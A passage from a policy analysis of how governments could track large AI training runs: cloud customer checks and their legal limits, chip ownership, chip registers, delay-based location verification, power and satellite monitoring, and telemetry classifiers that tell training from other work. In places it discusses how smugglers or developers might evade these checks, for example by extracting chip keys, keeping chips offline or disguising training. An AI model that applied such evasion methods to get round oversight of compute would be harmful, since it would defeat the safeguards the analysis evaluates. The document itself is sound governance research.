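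Commerce relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions in an emergency. Salgado and Litt replied that a general law does not override a later, more specific one. They also noted that Congress had amended the 1986 act to add an exception for threats to life, but had never added one for national emergencies declared by the president. The draft did not mention the conflict, which CDT, GNI, SIIA, BSA and USCBC also raised.

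The objection is strong but applies only to the reports. CDT accepted that the act lets the government require providers to keep records. SIIA argued that logging IP addresses would break a different law, which requires court approval to use devices that record whom people communicate with. This argument is weaker because the law lets providers make such records to run and protect their services, or with the user's consent.

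The reporting duty would conflict with the 1986 act even if thresholds were high or the regulator saw only flagged cases, because the act protects every customer's records, however few customers are affected. Congress could resolve the conflict by adding an exception to the act. It included a similar exception in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which limits officials' access to bank records but exempts reports that federal law requires. Having customers report for themselves would also avoid the conflict, since the 1986 act restricts only providers. CDT suggested that Commerce either drop the reporting duty or apply it only to companies outside the act.

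### Constitutional and European limits

If Congress did change the law, the Constitution would probably allow it. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but for decades the Supreme Court has held that it generally does not cover information a person voluntarily gives to a third party. In one leading case, *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the court upheld the law that makes banks keep records and report large transactions. In another, *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a customer had no protected interest in the cheques and deposit slips his bank held. A cloud customer's name and payment records look very similar to these bank records.

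*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the rule. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's mobile phone companies, using the kind of court order in the table above. The court decided, by five votes to four, that they had needed a warrant. The records gave a detailed history of the suspect's movements, and he had not shared them voluntarily in any real sense, because a phone creates them automatically. But the court called its decision narrow, left *Miller* in place, and said it was not considering collection for foreign affairs or national security.

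A company that rents 38,000 chips, by contrast, chooses its provider, and its chip-hours do not reveal anyone's private life. The log-in records come closer to *Carpenter*, since two years of IP addresses could show roughly where an administrator had been, but several federal appeals courts have refused to extend the decision to IP addresses. Foreign customers, the only ones who would have been reported under the draft, have an even weaker claim. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution.

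Providers have a better constitutional claim than their customers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that police could not punish a hotel for refusing to show its guest register unless the hotel first had a chance to seek neutral review. In 2019 a federal judge relied partly on that case to block a New York City law that required Airbnb to hand over data on its hosts every month. *Shultz* favours the government, though two justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of bank reporting would raise constitutional questions. A law that covered a few very large training runs would be easier to defend than one that covered every account.

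European law limits foreign governments' access to personal and business data. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. A company may still transfer the data if it has another legal ground, but the exception for important public interests covers only those that EU or member-state law recognises. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take steps to stop foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when disclosure would break European law. Such data could include the size and dates of a training run.

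SIIA feared that a rule giving American officials new access to customer records would endanger the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 agreement that lets European companies send personal data to many American companies. The framework depends on the United States protecting that data adequately, and the EU's highest court had struck down the previous arrangement. An agreement between governments would largely remove this concern. BSA proposed one, as did Allison and Triolo. Developers would report to their own governments, which would then exchange selected information.

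### Records collected for another purpose

Legal authority to collect data does not determine how officials may later use it. Commerce planned from the start for law enforcement to use the records, and chose the two-year retention period so that law enforcement could consult them if it suspected an account of malicious activity. When deciding whether to exempt a provider from the identity checks, the department would also have considered how far the provider voluntarily cooperated with investigators.

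After receiving a training report, Commerce could have demanded more information about any activity or risk that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer. Allison and Triolo identify three aims behind the rule: catching hackers, closing a gap in the export controls on China, and supervising advanced AI. A report made for one of these aims could easily be used for another, and the bureau that would have received it also enforces export controls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urged the bureau to clarify which risks the AI monitoring was meant to address, and to proceed with only the identity checks for the time being.

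If the regulator saw only flagged cases, it would routinely receive less data. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, most customers above the threshold would appear only in their providers' files, though an official with a subpoena could still ask for those files. Most flagged customers would have ties to particular countries, so the gain in privacy would be very unequal. A law could forbid officials to use the reports for unrelated purposes and penalise those who did. The draft contained no such rule, and a government could later repeal one, so careful design does less to prevent this misuse than to reduce the other harms.

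### Whether customers would leave

The trade associations also argued that because the draft bound American providers, customers who disliked it could go elsewhere. SIIA expected some to move to foreign clouds or to less secure hardware of their own. USCBC thought Huawei and Alibaba would benefit, especially in emerging markets where customers worry less about foreign data collection. BSA added that even a delay while the provider checked a new customer's identity would make foreign competitors more attractive.

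Higher costs would strengthen the effect. Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, while i2Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 per review. SIIA calculated that customer checks would cost the cloud industry $2.5 billion a year if it spent the same share of revenue on them as American banks did in 2019, about 5.2%. That estimate is based on cloud companies checking customers as widely as banks do, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a scheme for a few hundred customers, each paying many millions of dollars.

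The associations predicted that customers would leave American providers because of such checks, but gave no example of one who had. The draft never took effect, so it could not provide an example either. The November 2026 export rule on data centres is too recent to provide much evidence. Any departures it causes would also be hard to interpret, because the rule restricts the service Chinese companies can receive as well as requiring information about them.

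The argument is most convincing for small customers. Someone who rents a few servers can switch providers in days, and may well do so to avoid sending a passport. A high threshold exempts these customers. A developer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips on one network has fewer choices, because three American clouds dominate the market. Allison and Triolo noted that American officials could defend the rule by saying it would at first apply to only a handful of foreign companies. They also said that most of the leading AI companies in Europe and other democracies had already agreed to share detailed information about training with the US government.

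Unlike small customers, the largest developers can buy chips and run them themselves. Privacy alone is unlikely to make them do so, because it would cost far more than filling in a report. But privacy would give a developer that already wants its own cluster, because of price or control, another reason to build one. A monitoring regime based on cloud providers would then miss the kind of customer it was meant to find.

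## The case for tracking chips and sites, including clusters with no outside provider

Customer checks by compute providers don't cover developers that own and run their own clusters. People who want governments to track the hardware regard this as the main defect of customer checks. Large technology companies and state-backed laboratories are best able to buy their own chips and avoid the checks, which would then mostly collect information on developers with less money or nothing to hide.

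Every large training run needs chips, which come from a few designers, and a building that can power and cool them. A government that knew where the chips were could list the places capable of such a run without asking any cloud company about its customers.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips that it ran itself, so customer checks by cloud companies would not have covered the training. A duty to report large clusters would not have covered it either, because the chips together had only about a fiftieth of the peak computing rate at which the 2023 AI order counted a cluster as large.

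### Who owns the chips

The claim that the leading developers own their clusters is about half right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range | Owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
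| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own group |

On the central estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic used 48% of the total and owned almost none of the chips they used. The other 52% ran mostly on chips that the developer's corporate group owned. The ranges are wide enough that the rented share could be the larger one.

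Little of the rented half works like the ordinary cloud, where a customer pays by the hour and can leave at any time. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, under contracts that can last 20 years, according to its share prospectus (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

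Some of these leases come close to ownership. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners find the site and power and manage the data centre, while Anthropic leases the compute for five years. It wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could learn about its business from its use of their clouds.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes the same change across the industry, with leases and joint ventures increasingly separating the companies that use compute from those that own it. This helps customer checks because there is nearly always a second company on which the law can place the duty. But that company may be an investment vehicle that holds title to the chips and has no experience operating them. A law would have to specify whether the investor, the landlord or the company running the machines must do the checking.

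Chip owners can also become providers. SpaceX used its chips for its own AI developer, then agreed during 2026 to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. A duty on owners would cover those chips at all times, including when no outside customer was using them and a customer check would not apply. The duty would not need to apply to many companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

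### Making owners declare their clusters

President Biden's 2023 order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it had. The duty applied to single-site clusters with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a peak at or above the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which was also the threshold in the order's separate rule on foreign cloud customers.

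In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to turn this into a regular survey. Each quarter, American companies would report whether they planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a cluster above the 10^20 peak. The draft raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau would then send companies with such plans questions about training, the security of the weights and safety tests, which they would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

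This draft relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries that matter to defence. Unlike the rule on foreign cloud customers, it could therefore cover an American company training a model on its own chips. The revocation of the 2023 order removed the draft's main support, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final version.

Officials would have learned a cluster's owner, location and capacity from its report, possibly months before training began. The threshold was ambiguous, because neither text specified the number format. A peak of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, but about 51,000 at 8-bit, or about 20,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips at 8-bit.

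Officials also learn little about the largest companies from their capacity. If OpenAI's entire estimated fleet ran one job at 34% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 operations in about two days. SpaceXAI's would take less than six days. No developer would use its whole fleet this way, but by these estimates all five can cross the threshold whenever they choose. Officials would still need to know which runs the companies had started.

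### Asking the developer

The most direct way to find out is to ask the developer, regardless of who owns the chips. Two American states have passed laws that partly do this.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

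New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It closely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, and it creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

Neither law requires a developer to announce a training run, report its operation count to the state or disclose where its cluster is. Officials may therefore first hear of a model when the developer releases it or something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act comes closer to what supporters of monitoring want, because it requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will.

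All these laws depend on the developer's honesty. When an official receives no notice, they cannot tell whether a developer trained no model or trained one without reporting it, unless some other record shows that the developer had the means to train one. Hardware tracking could supply that record.

### Registers of chip sales

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global compute registry with a chain of custody for chips. The registry could work much like vehicle registration. The chip designer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would report selling, moving or destroying the chip. Adding up the entries by owner and address would reveal clusters, including those with no outside provider.

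Tracking chips is practical because few companies make the most advanced ones. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors as of 2023. Outsiders can already make rough estimates without a register. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI cannot fully break down a significant minority of the world's AI compute by owner. A register would be most useful for that minority.

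A register would miss any transfer that the seller hid. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after their first export. Even the first entry could be false. CSIS notes an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A perfect register would still record only who owned the chips, so it would show that Microsoft had bought them but not that OpenAI was using them.

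### Measuring distance by signal delay

Supporters want location checks to catch transfers that don't appear in a register. Satellite positioning works poorly for this because the signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative uses a "landmark" server at a known place.

The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. This kind of cryptographically signed statement by a chip about itself is called an attestation. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

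maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in neighbouring Singapore. If a signal takes 4 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server, or 400 if the signal travelled by fibre. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 over fibre, so the chip cannot be there.

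A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Shenzhen can appear further from Singapore than it is, but never nearer. A slow reply proves very little, because a busy network might add 30 milliseconds to the reply of a chip that is where it should be. The server therefore has to send repeated requests and use the fastest reply.

The method is weaker near borders. The Chinese city of Nanning is about 320 kilometres from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds to rule out Nanning. A worldwide system would need many servers close to the data centres it checks.

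The arithmetic also holds only if no other device can produce the real chip's signature. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A second machine near the landmark could then answer in the chip's place. They propose recognising the chip by its hardware characteristics instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. These tests were small, however, and provide little evidence of how the method would perform on millions of chips held by people trying to defeat it.

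A simpler way to evade the check is to keep the chip offline. The regulator knows that the chip has stopped answering, but not whether it is broken, in storage or in a secure building with no internet connection. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, therefore recommends combining delay checks with physical inspections and treating a missing or late reply as a lead to investigate. It argues that the system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would make smuggling more expensive, but that policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

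Checking a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what, which is the method's main shortcoming for finding out who trains powerful models. A chip in Johor would pass the location check whether a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese military laboratory was renting it. Chips might also sign statements about the work they do, but getting them to do so is a separate and harder problem.

### What Nvidia and Congress have done

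Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this. It lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses both server readings and communication delay. The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI clouds outside the United States to use it, and that their records would support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

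The announcement came the day before Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was due to face questions in Congress about chips reaching China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Huang told senators that week that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He added in his written evidence that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed, a customer now facing questions, was diverting chips.

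Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were GB200s, each worth about two and a half H100s, 100,000 chips would be only about 2% of Nvidia's estimated sales up to the end of 2025. The new requirement also leaves out most clusters that customer checks miss. It applies to companies that rent out chips abroad, so it doesn't cover American data centres or foreign developers that own their hardware. It also doesn't apply to chips from other designers, such as the Google and Amazon processors that Anthropic trains on.

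Congress is considering a broader rule for exports. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. In mid-November 2026 the act was still one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The Chip Security Act would help find smuggled clusters, but would not require American developers to disclose anything about their clusters at home.

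### Power use and satellite images

Large sites are hard to hide, whoever owns the chips. Analysts can look up construction and electricity permits and count the cooling units on satellite images. They can use that count to estimate how much heat a building gives off, and therefore how much power its computers draw. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana built to supply Anthropic held about 700,000 of Amazon's own chips, with the combined computing power of about 470,000 H100s.

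The method works best on sites that draw hundreds of megawatts. But 38,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days on about 55 megawatts, including their servers and network equipment. About 15,000 GB200s could do the same work on 31 megawatts. From above, a building of that size would look like hundreds of ordinary data centres.

Electricity meters give a steadier signal than photographs, but more sites are building their own power supply. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas power dedicated to data centres. The local electricity company may see little of what such a site uses. A gas plant needs a pipeline and, in most places, an air-pollution permit, so domestic officials could get the same information from those sources. If a country wanted to keep a site secret, foreign observers would have only photographs.

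Images do not show who uses a site, either. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably the only user of a second large Amazon site, in Mississippi, but is less sure of this than about Indiana. Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between its own researchers, its cloud customers and its other products. Outsiders also cannot see whether chips are being used to develop models or serve users, and OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI could not estimate the size of OpenAI's fleet with much confidence until OpenAI disclosed its total power use.

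### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can answer some of these questions by visiting a site, where they can compare serial numbers with a register, count the chips, ask staff what the machines are for and, if the law allows, read the job records. They can also check offline sites, for which the Chip Security Act would accept periodic audits. But a visit covers one site on one day, and CSET expects inspections to become expensive compared with delay checks as the number of chips grows. Inspecting the few owners of very large clusters is much more practical than inspecting every buyer of a few servers.

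Employees see what happens between visits, and a frontier training run involves so many people that it is difficult to keep them all quiet for months. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its special protections are for staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so a data centre technician who noticed an unusual job might not qualify. More fundamentally, no American law requires developers to declare a training run, so an employee who reveals an undeclared one has not exposed a breach of any reporting duty.

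### The dispute over hidden access

Nvidia objected to giving outsiders control over chips, using the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It had a built-in way for officials to read messages, and researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber accepted optional software that the owner controls, but not hardware that someone else controls.

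Supporters of the bill reply that it requires none of these things. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A delay check can use the chips' existing security features, and it reads no customer data.

The industry also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do it. Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own location software, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend for ordinary data centres with an internet connection. This requirement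 also departs from Reber's principle that such software should be optional. None of this shows that the checks would withstand a skilled smuggler, and it doesn't weaken Nvidia's case against remote shutdown.

Chinese officials suspect that Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, already has a backdoor. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the alleged risks and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

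Some advocates of tracking have given the regulator reason to worry. IAPS's early report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggested that regulators might later lock or slow down chips in restricted places. The "pause button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues want would also rely partly on such controls. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected chip shipments, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Those devices were separate from the chips and were for criminal investigations, but they may still worry a foreign buyer.

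Publishing the software and letting independent experts test it would reduce some of this suspicion. Having a certified third party run the servers, as CSET proposes, would help too, though certification by the US government will not reassure Beijing. No audit can prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains no hidden function, and Congress could repeal a ban on kill switches. The suspicion is therefore a lasting drawback of the policy, and it may lead some buyers to choose Chinese chips that no American system can track.

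The privacy objection is easier to answer. Tracking would follow every covered chip for as long as the rule applied, including chips in clusters far too small to train a frontier model. A full log would show a company's growth and the movement of its equipment between sites, which would be useful to a thief or saboteur. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that a tracking mandate does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips.

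Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a delay check run at intervals gives only a maximum distance. That may give officials less information than the delivery address on the invoice. Unlike customer checks, the delay check doesn't require passports or home addresses. Nvidia's software is potentially more intrusive because it also monitors how the chips perform. A rule could limit the data leaving the customer's site to the chip's identity and the time of its reply.

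### Tracking alongside customer checks

These measures cannot replace customer checks, because for rented compute they identify the owner of the chips rather than the company using them. If the 2024 draft had been in force, Amazon would have had to report its Indiana campus, where the chips' peak performance is several times the threshold. The report would have named Amazon as the owner, but officials would have needed a customer record or Anthropic's own report to learn who was training models there.

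When a developer's own group owns a cluster, there is no customer record to collect, so it would be useful for the owner to declare the cluster and the developer to declare each large run. Chip registers, electricity records, images and inspections would then be used mainly to check that the declarations were complete. An undeclared run on a declared cluster would be much harder to detect than an undeclared 300-megawatt site, which the owner would struggle to explain.

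Location checks on every chip would help most with smuggled chips, which no provider or honest owner will report, and least with companies such as Google and Meta, whose large sites are already well known. The checks are therefore mainly a tool for enforcing export controls, with a secondary use in finding hidden clusters.

US rules are weakest where they are most needed. Federal law does not require owners to declare clusters or developers to declare training runs, and state laws do not fill the gap. The federal government therefore has to rely on companies' voluntary disclosures and outside estimates for roughly half of the compute that the five leading developers use.

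## What a provider can tell about a workload without reading code or data

Chip registers and location checks can show where a cluster is and who owns it, but not what it is computing. A cloud provider is better placed to find out because it runs the machines. Reading its customers' code and data would give it the answer, but would also expose the secrets that developers most want to protect. How much privacy customers lose to monitoring therefore depends largely on how much a provider can learn without reading either.

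### Five kinds of data

Heim and colleagues sorted the available data into five kinds, based on interviews with providers and the privacy policies of large and small clouds. They use "node" to mean a single server in the cluster.

| Kind of data | Does the provider already hold it? | What it reveals | How easily could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity, such as name, billing address, payment card and IP addresses | Yes | Who holds the account | Easily, in many cases |
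| Billing, such as the type and number of chips and the hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all, because the provider keeps the record |
| Cluster-level readings, such as power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Whether many chips are working on one job, and roughly how hard | Only by changing the work itself, which would probably slow it down |
| Node-level readings, such as how busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers do | The likely type of work and a closer count of operations | Only by changing the work itself, if the provider controls the monitoring software |
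| Code and data | No, by design | The model's design, training data and safety tests | With difficulty, if the provider could match the code to what the chips ran |

Billing records and cluster-level readings are the most useful data for spotting a large training run, and they contain little personal information. Identity data is personal and fairly easy to fake, and it doesn't show what the chips are doing. A provider needs it only to identify who is running a job it has already noticed.

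Node-level readings are less dependable because they normally come from software on the server. A tenant who rents bare machines or a company that runs its own cluster controls that software and could send false readings. Heim and colleagues also warn that analysing some of these readings could expose details of a customer's data.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has run or could have run. A provider can base this estimate on the hardware it has allocated or on what that hardware did.

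The first method needs only billing records and an assumed utilisation. Assuming 100% gives an upper limit on the compute a customer could have used, and even that limit can clear most customers. About 6,500 H100s running at their 8-bit peak would need 90 days to reach 10^26 operations, so a provider can rule out anyone who rented fewer chips over the same period. Using the 16-bit peak instead would raise the threshold to 13,000 chips, and the provider might wrongly clear a customer who trained with 8-bit numbers.

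The provider can measure actual use by reading counters inside the chips that record how many instructions they have executed, so it does not have to guess utilisation. It can also estimate use from the data flowing to and from each chip's memory, or from the power the chip draws. Power is a rough guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done, although calibrating the estimate for a particular chip helps.

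Neither method gives the size of a single training run. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 180 days and uses them at 34% of their peak rate. The total is about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The customer may have used all of that compute to train one model, or a third of it to train each of three models. Some may also have gone to experiments or to answering users' questions.

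Even if the customer trained only one model, the chips may have done more arithmetic than the training needed. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Training involves a forward pass, which runs data through the model, and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. Repeating the whole forward pass therefore adds about a third to the count, so of 10^26 measured operations, only 7.5 × 10^25 might have been necessary.

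An upper limit can still be enough to rule out a prohibited run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator account for so much of its chip time that too little remains for such a run. The customer with 20,000 chips would need to show only that a tenth of its computing went to serving users, because the remaining 9.4 × 10^25 operations would be too few for a run above the threshold.

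Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between chips. Each chip could exchange data quickly with, say, 127 others, but only slowly with the rest of the cluster. This would make a large training run impractical, whatever software the customer used. Specialised network equipment and inspections could enforce the limit without anyone seeing the code. But the limit might also slow down legitimate services that handle images or video, and developers might find ways to train with less communication.

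All these totals cover only one provider's chips, unless providers share their records.

### Recognising a training run

Workload classification means inferring from usage data whether a customer is training a model, running one or doing something else. The size of the order is the simplest clue. In the earlier example, the start-up's steady load and lack of outside traffic also revealed what it was doing. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to produce regular traffic patterns between servers as well.

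Training also has a distinctive repeating pattern. In each cycle, the chips run forward and backward passes, then update the model's weights. The update depends more on moving data through memory than on arithmetic, so power use usually dips briefly during it. Running a finished model needs only forward passes.

A classifier has to follow the readings over time to recognise this rhythm, because other work can look like training in a single snapshot. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 chip. In 35% of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training.

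Heim and colleagues cite experiments on the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, as evidence that classification can work. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published readings from 3,430 labelled jobs covering ten model architectures, divided into 26 variants. The readings included each chip's power use, temperature and memory use. The paper's best classifier identified the variant from one minute of readings about 93% of the time. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) raised this to just over 95% by summarising the readings from the whole job.

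But all the labelled jobs were training jobs. The experiments showed that a classifier could tell one kind of training from another, not that it could tell training from running a finished model. There are other reasons to doubt that the 95% would carry over to a frontier cluster:

- The researchers ran the jobs themselves, with more standardised software and data than a commercial cloud would see.
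- The models were small by today's standards, and the cluster had 448 Nvidia V100s, a much older chip than the H100.
- Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the data by chip instead of by job. Readings from two chips working on the same job could therefore have appeared in both the training data and the test, which would have made the test easier.

If a provider can identify a model's architecture from routine readings, those readings also raise a privacy problem, because they contain commercial information and the provider may sell rival models. Egan and Heim argued that controlling access through the cloud need not involve a privacy trade-off because providers already hold usage information. Their argument holds for chip-hours but is harder to defend for detailed readings from inside the servers. A provider could reduce the risk by keeping only the classifier's output and deleting the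 readings.

### Newer tests

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a classifier could tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200. They took nine built-in readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which required access to code or data. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It was also at least 99.4% accurate at classifying undisguised work on types of chip it had not seen before, so a provider could use it on new hardware without collecting examples first.

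Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, and told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy. An outside probe avoids false readings from the server's own software, but someone has to install and guard it. That would be a large undertaking at a site with tens of thousands of chips.

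Disguising training made it harder to spot, and detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case. But the disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Fast power measurements have privacy risks. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover models' designs and weights, and to reconstruct users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp themselves sampled the current about ten million times a second, but their classifier was still about 95% accurate at 1/256 of that rate. A regulator could therefore require slower measurements and lose little accuracy.

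Neither study used a cluster of several servers, let alone the thousands of chips in a large training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Large runs may be easier to recognise, because so many chips have to work in step. Rahman and Tajdari found some support for this, as their classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips.

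### How many alerts would be right

An accuracy of 95% sounds high, but it can still produce mostly false alerts when the thing a provider is looking for is rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 workloads, of which 10 are training runs that it must report. Its classifier correctly identifies 95% of the reportable runs and 95% of everything else:

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

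share of alerts that are right = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

About five out of six alerts would concern a customer with nothing to report. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. At those rates, the same 1,000 workloads would produce about 9.9 true alerts and 30.3 false ones, so only about a quarter of the alerts would be correct. For half to be correct, the provider would have to wrongly flag only about 1% of other workloads.

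Billing records can solve much of this problem. Most of the 1,000 customers will have rented too little hardware to reach the threshold, and the provider can exclude them before it runs the classifier. If that leaves 30 workloads, including all 10 reportable ones, a classifier with 95% accuracy would produce 9.5 true alerts and one false one, so about 90% of the alerts would be correct. The provider would also avoid analysing detailed readings from the other 970, which is better for privacy.

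This arithmetic assumes that each workload is classified once. Rahman and Tajdari's figures are for 30-second stretches of readings, and a 90-day job contains about 259,000 such stretches. The provider can average out random errors over the length of the job, but if a particular service looks like training, the classifier will keep making the same mistake.

Even when the classifier correctly recognises training, the customer may be training several small models, none of which the provider has to report. To rule this out, the provider would have to ask the customer or find further evidence. Heim and colleagues consider even a 5% error rate potentially too high for reports to a regulator, and recommend a follow-up investigation when the classification is uncertain.

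### Checking what the customer declares

If the customer first declares its workload, the provider only has to check whether the readings match the declaration. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector briefly review the code while recording the chips' power use, and afterwards monitor only the power. The customer would have to reveal its code once instead of continuously.

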